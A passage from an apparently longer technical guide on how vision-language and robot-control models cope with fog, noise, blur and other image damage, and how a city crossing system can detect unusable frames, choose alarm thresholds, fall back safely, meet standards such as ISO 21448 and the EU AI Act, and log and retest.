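| Colour changes | 61.7 | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Rotation | 73.3 | 85.9 | 94.4 |
| Shift | 74.6 | 72.3 | 92.7 |

RobustVLA lost only half a point on clean images and handled noise, dead pixels and shifts much better than random corruption did. The blur result means little because the blur barely affected π0. Guo and colleagues call it motion blur, but their program applies a mild, even softening with a width of 1 pixel. Each fault was tested at only one strength, so the table does not show where RobustVLA would begin to fail. Training and testing also appear to share the same kinds of camera fault. On the main unfamiliar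 disturbance, a push against the arm, RobustVLA raised success only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

The researchers also tested RobustVLA on a real robot arm, with four tasks and 25 demonstrations of each. Without disturbances, every method succeeded every time. With disturbances to the camera image, the surroundings, the instructions and the movements, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 points higher than that of π0. A real neon lamp changed the lighting, but software added the camera faults, as in the simulation.

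RobustVLA's advantage over π0 came partly from the small number of demonstrations. On the first task, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of disturbed trials after 25 demonstrations and 65.0% after 100, while RobustVLA went from 92.5% to 95.0%. A deployer whose robot fails under disturbances might therefore record more demonstrations before trying a new training method.

### Filtering noise between the encoder and the language model

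In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the model's design and used no simulated noise, blur or weather in training. They started with VLA-Adapter, a small VLA with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, and replaced the projector that links the encoder to the language model.

Suppose *X* is a table with one row for each patch and one column for each channel, a position in the image vectors. The new part first measures how strongly the channels rise and fall together across the image:

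*G* = (*XW*)ᵀ*X*

where *W* holds learned weights. It turns each value in *G* into a gate between 0 and 1, *A* = sigmoid(*τG*), with a learned scale *τ*. It then multiplies a transformed copy of the image vectors, *V*, by these gates. The idea is that an object affects many channels at the same patches, whereas random noise does not, so the gates should let the object through and hold back the noise.

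Filtering can also remove fine detail that a gripper needs. StableVLA therefore keeps an ordinary projector and adds the filtered version to it:

*Z* = MLP(*X*) + tanh(*λ*) · *VA*

In their explanation, Fu and colleagues expect gates near zero for unrelated channels, but the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. Their longer derivation includes a learned threshold that could lower this value, but the formula for the working model omits it. The experiments show that the design helps, but they don't establish that it helps by shutting out noisy channels.

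#### Success by severity

Fu and colleagues tested severities 3 to 5 of the ImageNet-C corruptions. The table shows the percentage success rate on LIBERO's long tasks under Gaussian noise.

| Model | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVLA | 93.6 | 82.8 | 53.6 | 25.0 |
| VLA-Adapter | 94.4 | 69.4 | 37.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.4 | 74.6 | 47.6 | 13.8 |
| π0.5 | 92.0 | 88.4 | 73.2 | 13.0 |
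| StableVLA with a softmax filter | 93.2 | 59.2 | 28.8 | 3.4 |

The last row shows a variant that Fu and colleagues built for comparison and rejected, not StableVLA itself. The variant replaces StableVLA's independent gates with softmax, which divides a fixed total weight among the channels. StableVLA itself fell from 93.6% to 25.0%, which is far better than VLA-Adapter, but it still failed in three out of four attempts.

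Averaged over 18 corruptions at severity 5, StableVLA completed 45.3% of the long tasks, compared with 26.2% for VLA-Adapter and 47.7% for π0.5. The gain over VLA-Adapter depended heavily on the corruption. StableVLA raised success from 12.6% to 57.0% in simulated fog and from zero to 52.6% at low contrast, but lowered it from 31.8% to 16.2% under elastic warping and from 81.4% to 73.8% under JPEG compression. It succeeded in 1% of attempts under the strongest motion blur, so a fast-moving robot still needs a short camera exposure.

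#### Oil and plastic on a real lens

Fu and colleagues then tested three models on a two-armed robot. They added noise and blur in software, smeared oil on the lens and, separately, put a plastic cover over it. The table shows the average success rate over four tasks, in per cent, calculated from the losses they report.

| Camera image | π0.5 | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
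| Simulated noise | 20.9 | 7.6 | 33.3 |
| Simulated blur | 56.7 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| Oil on the lens | 62.5 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Plastic cover | 52.5 | 20.0 | 47.5 |

The paper highlights how little StableVLA lost compared with its own clean results. By that measure, StableVLA did best on average under every fault. But π0.5 had much better clean results and still completed more tasks with oil or plastic on the lens. It was ahead in six of the eight combinations of task and physical fault, tied in one, and behind in the one shown in the paper's opening figure.

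Each figure for oil or plastic is based on only 40 attempts and has a standard error of up to 8 points. The differences between StableVLA and π0.5 could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between StableVLA and VLA-Adapter under the plastic cover is less likely to be. Wiping the lens is easier than changing the model, but the new projector looks worthwhile for someone who already uses VLA-Adapter. Someone choosing a robot model from scratch would do at least as well with π0.5, unless sensor noise is the main problem or the computer is too small for its 3 billion parameters.

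### Radar and thermal cameras

If fog has removed all trace of a person from an image, neither restoring the image nor training the model further can reveal whether the person is there. A sensor that works at another wavelength may still detect them.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, so it gives distance and speed directly, even in fog, dust and glare. But it shows shapes poorly and may not distinguish a person standing still from a post. A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so a person stands out in darkness and headlights do not dazzle it. Thick fog weakens the image, and on a hot day the pavement may be as warm as the person, which makes the person harder to pick out. The image does not show print or the colour of a signal, and the camera needs a special window because ordinary glass blocks the radiation.

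Suppose that in fog the camera and VLM miss 60% of waiting people and a radar misses 10%. If the errors are independent and the city holds traffic whenever either system reports someone, the combination misses 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%, of them. It also raises more false alarms, in 6.9% of empty scenes if the camera system raises them in 2% and the radar in 5%. The city would probably accept a few more needless stops in return for far fewer misses. Independence is a reasonable starting point for fog, which mainly affects the camera, but a parked van can hide a person from both.

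Feeding thermal or radar data into the VLM is harder than running a separate detector for each sensor and combining the results outside the VLM with a fixed rule. The VLM's encoder learned mostly from ordinary photographs, so results for those photographs do not apply to thermal images, and most VLMs have no input for radar echoes. Describing the radar's result in the question would weaken the check, because the model might repeat it.

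### Matching the remedy to the problem

Access to the weights and time limits often rule out options before accuracy is compared. A city that uses a commercial VLM over the internet can't retrain its encoder or replace its projector, and a robot can't wait 55 seconds for a restored image.

| Remedy | Degradation it suits | Access to model weights | Time it adds during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, lens and codec settings | Noise, blur, dirt, glare and heavy compression | Not needed | None |
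| Fast restorer such as the CRT | Known, recurring faults, such as missing lines or drops on the lens | Not needed | 10 to 50 milliseconds |
| Model that redraws the image, such as Robust-U1 | Mixed damage, for questions about the general scene but not for digits | Needed | About 25 to 55 seconds |
| Adjustment of weights during use | Slow, lasting changes, with regular checks against known answers | Needed | Extra computing at each update |
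| Reasoning about damage, as in Robust-R1 | Visible damage, where a person reads the whole answer | Needed for training | The time to write a longer answer |
| Latent denoising | Varied damage that nobody can list in advance | Needed for training | Little or none |
| Retraining on corruptions, as in RobustVLA | Faults that the deployer can name and simulate | Needed for training | Little or none |
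| New projector, as in StableVLA | Noise, fog and low contrast, but not strong motion blur or warping | Needed for training | Little, with under 10 million extra parameters |
| Radar or thermal camera | Fog, darkness and glare that hide the object completely | Not needed if a separate program combines the results | Little if the sensors run side by side |

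## Detecting bad images in use and falling back

Even after the city improves the camera and the model, some frames from the crossing will be too poor to use. A degradation detection component checks during use whether a frame is good enough to rely on. If not, the system switches to a fallback, such as the signal's fixed timer.

### Setting the threshold on task error

A detector usually calculates a score for each frame and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Scores for how good a picture looks are poor predictors of a model's errors. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, recorded how 75 vision models responded to 2.5 million degraded images. Two quality scores trained on people's opinions had rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.29 with the accuracy of image classifiers. A score that the researchers trained on the models' own results reached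 0.66.

Even a score trained this way suits only the task it was trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained theirs on classification and applied it to object detection, its correlation with the detectors' performance was 0.54, compared with 0.81 when they trained it on detection. It also did worse on slight degradations than on severe ones. None of the 75 models was a VLM, but the effect of degradation on VLMs also depends on the task. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, defocus blur lowered LLaVA-v1.6's accuracy at reading text from 63.8% to 51.5%, while its accuracy on science questions with pictures rose slightly, from 71.3% to 72.1%. A threshold strict enough for reading labels would therefore reject many pictures that are good enough for other questions.

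The city should choose its threshold from labelled frames, such as those with the volunteer at the kerb. For each candidate threshold, it counts the frames that the detector would accept and the wrong answers among them. Suppose a test of 1,000 frames gives these results:

| Minimum score | Frames accepted | Wrong answers among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 30 | 900 | 27 | 3.0% |
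| 50 | 750 | 6 | 0.8% |
| 70 | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |

If the city tolerates a 1% error rate, a minimum of 50 looks right, and raising it to 70 would reject another 250 frames for no benefit. But six errors in 750 independent frames are compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%, so the city needs more frames before it can rely on this threshold.

### Signals that a frame is unreliable

#### Camera and codec readings

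Camera settings can reveal several degradations before any software analyses the picture. High gain points to noise, and long exposure points to motion blur. The codec's quantisation steps indicate compression damage, and the number of lost packets indicates transmission damage. These checks take almost no computing time, but they have to run before upload because commercial services may discard the camera's metadata.

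However, fog, dirt on the lens and a wrong focus setting can leave all these readings normal. Most robustness benchmarks also contain only finished image files, so they cannot be used to test how well camera settings predict a model's errors.

The best argument for checking the image before the model sees it comes from *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026), which tested two small models on photographs of food. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and the average probability it assigned to the words of its answers fell by 6. A simple brightness measurement would have flagged these images.

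#### Unusual encoder outputs

A detector can also compare the vision encoder's output with its outputs for usable frames from the same site. If *v* is the average image vector of a new frame, *μ* the mean of such vectors over the usable frames and Σ their covariance, a common measure of how unusual the frame is is

*D*² = (*v* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*v* − *μ*)

This can catch a degradation that nobody predicted, but it measures how unfamiliar a frame is rather than whether the model will get it wrong. The first snowfall may raise an alarm although everyone at the kerb is clearly visible. A dim winter evening may pass because the reference frames include many like it, even if the model misreads it. The method also needs access to an encoder. A city that uses a commercial model would have to run a separate encoder, which may not share the model's weaknesses.

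Monitors for robots often use a model's internal activations more directly. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses a linear formula to estimate the robot's progress on its task from a VLA's activations, and looks for departures from the expected progress. Training needs only successful demonstrations, and the monitor detected failures as well as or better than two existing monitors. If fog hides a pallet, the estimate might stop rising, but by then the robot has already lost time or made a wrong movement.

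*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) aims to warn earlier by predicting the consequences of a proposed movement before the robot makes it. Training the monitor requires failed runs as well as successful ones. Both monitors were built to detect robot failures in general, so a deployer would still have to test them on degraded images.

#### Disagreement between repeated answers

If a model gives different answers when asked the same question several times, at least some of them are wrong. Repeating the question also works as a check on commercial models that do not provide their probabilities. Sui and colleagues warn that the number of samples, the randomness setting and the prompt all need checking.

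Agreement between samples is weaker evidence than disagreement. If fog leads a model to give "no" a probability of 99%, ten independent samples will all be "no" about 90% of the time, whether or not someone is waiting. Asking about successive frames doesn't solve the problem, because the same fog affects them all.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which measures how much a robot's planned movements change from one moment to the next. A robot can also move steadily towards the wrong place, so Sentinel uses a VLM to check from video whether the task is progressing. Fog may hide an object, such as a pallet, from both the robot's policy and the VLM.

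#### Asking the model

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested directly whether models report that they cannot see. They estimated the distance to every point in 1,000 photographs and used the haze model to add fog, with visibility from 250 metres down to 2 metres. They asked five small models to identify the object in a red box by choosing from four options. In a separate run, they added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". They also asked yes-or-no questions about the object. The table shows the results at a visibility of 7.8 metres.

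| Model | Objects identified correctly | Average probability of the chosen answer | Chose "too unclear" when identifying objects | Chose "too unclear" on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 82% | 85% | 1% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 68% | 97% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 82% | 92% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 85% | 95% | 9% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | 39% | 100% | 100% |

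Guessing would correctly identify 25% of the objects, so the first four models were far too confident. They usually chose the "too unclear" option when identifying objects but hardly ever on yes-or-no questions. SmolVLM2's apparent caution doesn't help detect bad images, because it also chose that option for 96% of the objects in clear pictures.

This matters at the crossing because "Is anyone waiting to cross?" is a yes-or-no question. The city could instead ask what is at the marked place on the kerb and offer "a pedestrian", "a bicycle", "nothing" and "too unclear to decide". It would have to test this version first, because every red box in the study contained an object, so "nothing" was never the right answer. The wording of the last option also matters, because Qwen3-VL-2B chose it for 53% of the objects instead of 85% when it was "I don't know".

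The probabilities were useful in light fog. At a visibility of 62.5 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a wrong one in 98% of comparisons. At 2 metres it did so in 53%, about the same as chance. In fog or murky water with visibility below 16 metres, answers with a probability of at least 90% were right only about half the time.

Ferdous found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones very well in most conditions, scoring 92% on clean images. But Qwen2-VL-2B was right on 99% of about 100 clean images, so that score depends on a single wrong answer.

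Fauzan and Surya also compared their fog with ImageNet-C's five severities and found that these correspond to typical visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. Accuracy in their scenes hardly fell until visibility was much lower. If a city tested its detector only on ImageNet-C fog, the test might therefore leave out the frames that are most important to detect. The distances don't apply directly to roads, where the objects that matter are often farther away.

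Larger models are not necessarily better at judging what they can see. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models to predict how much accuracy they would lose as images got worse. For blur, 23 of 25 open models overestimated the loss. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much better, but the average loss of other models was still slightly more accurate than these two models' own predictions. A deployer who wants a rough estimate before testing can therefore get a better one from other models' results than by asking the model itself.

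Models also decline at the wrong times. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), no model scored above 55% on both the share of its refusals that were justified and the share of problem images it refused. The study covered hidden objects and misleading viewpoints, not fog. Models can also guess instead of refusing. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) reports that a Claude model correctly recognised a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence, but when the same photograph was strongly blurred, the model placed it at Lake Como in Italy with 75% confidence.

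| Signal | What it can catch | What it can miss | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score trained on task error | Degradations like those in its training | Slight damage and new tasks | Labelled frames from the site |
| Camera and codec readings | Darkness, noise, motion blur, compression, lost packets | Fog, dirt, wrong focus | Access to the camera and codec |
| Unusual encoder outputs | Degradations that nobody predicted | Bad conditions that are common in the reference frames | An open encoder |
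| Repeated answers | Borderline cases | A wrong answer that the model gives every time | Time and money for several answers |
| A "too unclear" option | Thick fog, when the model has to identify an object | Most cases in which the question is yes-or-no | A tested prompt |

Camera readings and a score trained on task error are a sensible start for the crossing because they fail for different reasons. The "too unclear" option takes little work to add, but the city should not depend on it alone.

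### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1% of frames are unusable, and the detector flags 95% of them but also flags 2% of good frames. Out of 10,000 frames, it flags 95 of the 100 unusable ones and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 95 of the 293 flagged frames, or about one in three, are actually unusable.

If *p* is the share of unusable frames, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of good frames that raise an alarm, the share of alarms that are right is

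*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same detector's alarms are correct 92% of the time on a foggy morning when 20% of frames are unusable, but less than 5% of the time in a dry month when only 0.1% are. People who have dealt with false alarms through the dry months may ignore the real ones when fog returns.

Whether one in three is acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. If an alarm only switches the signal to its timer, the city can accept many false ones. But if 200 crossings each send a frame every minute and an operator has to check every alarm, good frames alone would cause about 5,700 alarms a day, or four a minute.

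The city could require three alarms in a row before it calls the operator. If false alarms were independent, this would remove almost all of them. However, a low sun can cause false alarms for many minutes, and waiting for two more frames delays the response to real fog by two minutes.

### Warning early enough

A correct alarm can still come too late. Rearranging the earlier formula for a driver's braking time gives the distance *d* that a car needs to stop from speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and braking at *a*:

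*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², that is 45 + 75, or 120 metres. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the driver can't stop for a stationary car that appears at the limit of visibility, and hits it at about 56 km/h. Solving the formula for speed gives

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*)

which is 26.8 m/s for *d* = 100. The car must therefore slow to below about 27 m/s before it enters the fog.

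Even that is optimistic, because a grey car in front of a grey road may not be detectable until it is much closer than the reported visibility. The time the system takes to detect a hazard and alert the driver also adds to the driver's reaction time. The table gives the highest speed from which the car can stop.

| Time from first sight of the obstacle to braking | Obstacle visible at 100 m | Obstacle visible at 50 m |
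|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 96 km/h | 62 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 82 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 5 s | 57 km/h | 31 km/h |

The car also needs room to slow down. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 108 to 62 km/h takes about 150 metres, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond to the warning travels another 45 metres. The warning would therefore have to come almost 200 metres before the fog. A detector that only triggers once its own camera is in the fog is too late, but a weather report, a roadside visibility sensor or a message from a car ahead might give enough warning.

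A test of single frames does not measure any of this. The deployer should also record how long each alarm comes before the last safe moment to act, and count any later alarm as a miss. In the Full Self-Driving investigation, the alleged problem is that alerts came too late or not at all.

### Fallbacks and how they fail

Slowing down gives the system more time and shortens the stopping distance. It fails if the obstacle is invisible at any useful distance, or if a driver behind in the same fog doesn't expect a slow car. Stopping in a traffic lane can be worse than continuing slowly, so the vehicle needs somewhere else to stop. Frequent false alarms create a similar danger by making the car brake for no visible reason.

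Handing over to a person works only if that person is attentive and sees more than the system does. A driver looking at a phone may need 5 seconds or more to understand the situation and brake. In the table, a 5-second delay lowers the safe speed from 96 to 57 km/h. The car should therefore start slowing when it issues the alert instead of waiting for the driver to respond. NHTSA (2026) asks Tesla whether drivers can swipe away visibility alerts, which would let them dismiss a warning while the hazard remains.

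Even an attentive remote operator may have only the same foggy picture as the model. To make the operator a useful fallback, the city has to provide another source of information, such as radar or a second camera closer to the kerb.

When an app can't read a picture, such as a blind person's photo of a medicine label, asking for another one helps only if something changes between the two. The app should therefore tell the user what to change. After two or three failed attempts, it should suggest another way to get the information, because a frustrated user may accept a guess.

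Abstention fails when the rest of the system treats a missing answer as harmless. If the signal controller treats "can't tell" as "nobody is waiting", it may hold pedestrians at the kerb indefinitely or cut their crossing time short. The city should test what the controller does with every possible reply and when no reply arrives.

A stricter condition for returning to normal control than for leaving it also helps. If the timer takes over when the score falls below 50 and normal control resumes at 51, a score that hovers around 50 will switch the signal back and forth. Requiring the score to stay above 60 for several minutes before normal control resumes prevents this.

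### What standards and law require

The first step is to set limits on the conditions in which the system may operate. SAE J3016, a widely used standard of definitions for automated driving, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is designed to work, which can include weather, time of day and type of road. Each limit should be something that a sensor or a person can measure, such as "visibility above 150 metres", because a limit such as "not in fog" is of little use unless the system can recognise fog.

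ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera in thick fog may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip. Under ISO 21448, developers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk, test for hazards they don't yet know about, and keep monitoring after release. The standard applies to road vehicles and is not itself a law, but the same approach would suit the crossing.

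Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve this. It covers deliberate attacks separately, so evidence about attacks alone would not be enough to show this resilience. It does not set a minimum accuracy or specify the fog density for tests.

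These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk. These include safety components in road traffic management, so that date could apply to the crossing. The later date is for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Cars are mostly outside Article 15 because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-approval rules.

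### Logging, incident review and retesting

After an accident, investigators need to know what the model received and what the system did with its answer. For each decision, the log should include the time, the resized image or a way to reproduce it, the exposure, gain and bitrate, the detector's score and threshold, the prompt, the answer, any alarm, and any fallback used. It should also record the versions of the camera software, codec and model. Since the images show people, the city needs rules on who can see them and when to delete them.

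NHTSA's requests to Tesla are a useful checklist for reviewing an incident. For each crash, the agency asks for the software version, the number and type of visibility alerts during the drive, the time between the last alert and the crash, and video. It also asks for counts of correct and false alarms, the thresholds that trigger them, and the conditions the system cannot recognise. Reviewers should examine near misses in the same way, because serious accidents are too rare to reveal most problems.

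Reviewing only the detector's alarms will never uncover the unusable frames it accepts. In the base-rate example, it accepts 9,707 of 10,000 frames. Only 5 of those accepted frames are unusable, or about one in 1,900, so finding one by random checks would take a long time. The city will find more by checking frames from foggy hours and frames just above the threshold, along with a small random sample to catch problems that nobody suspected.

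A gradual rise in one camera's alarm rate during clear weather may mean that its lens is dirty. A sudden fall after an update may mean that the detector has stopped working, since a new codec can smooth away the noise that the detector measures.

Retesting depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Camera, lens or camera software | New labelled frames from the site, because old ones contain the old camera's noise and blur |
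| Codec, bitrate or resizing | Stored high-quality frames, compressed and resized with the new settings |
| Model or prompt | The same stored frames, including black and swapped images |
| Any of these | The detector's threshold, the fallback and the time from degradation to response |

A new model needs a new threshold, even if it is more accurate on clean images, because a threshold tuned for one model could be wrong for another. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox*, simulated snow lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on mathematical questions from 61.6% to 52.9%, while LLaVA-v1.6's rose from 26.5% to 28.7%.

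Before switching, the city can run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, without letting the new one control the signal, and compare their answers on the same frames. If those weeks are sunny, the city should keep the old version ready until the new one has been tested in real fog. With a commercial service, the city should also ask for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, since the provider could otherwise replace the model before the city has tested the new one.
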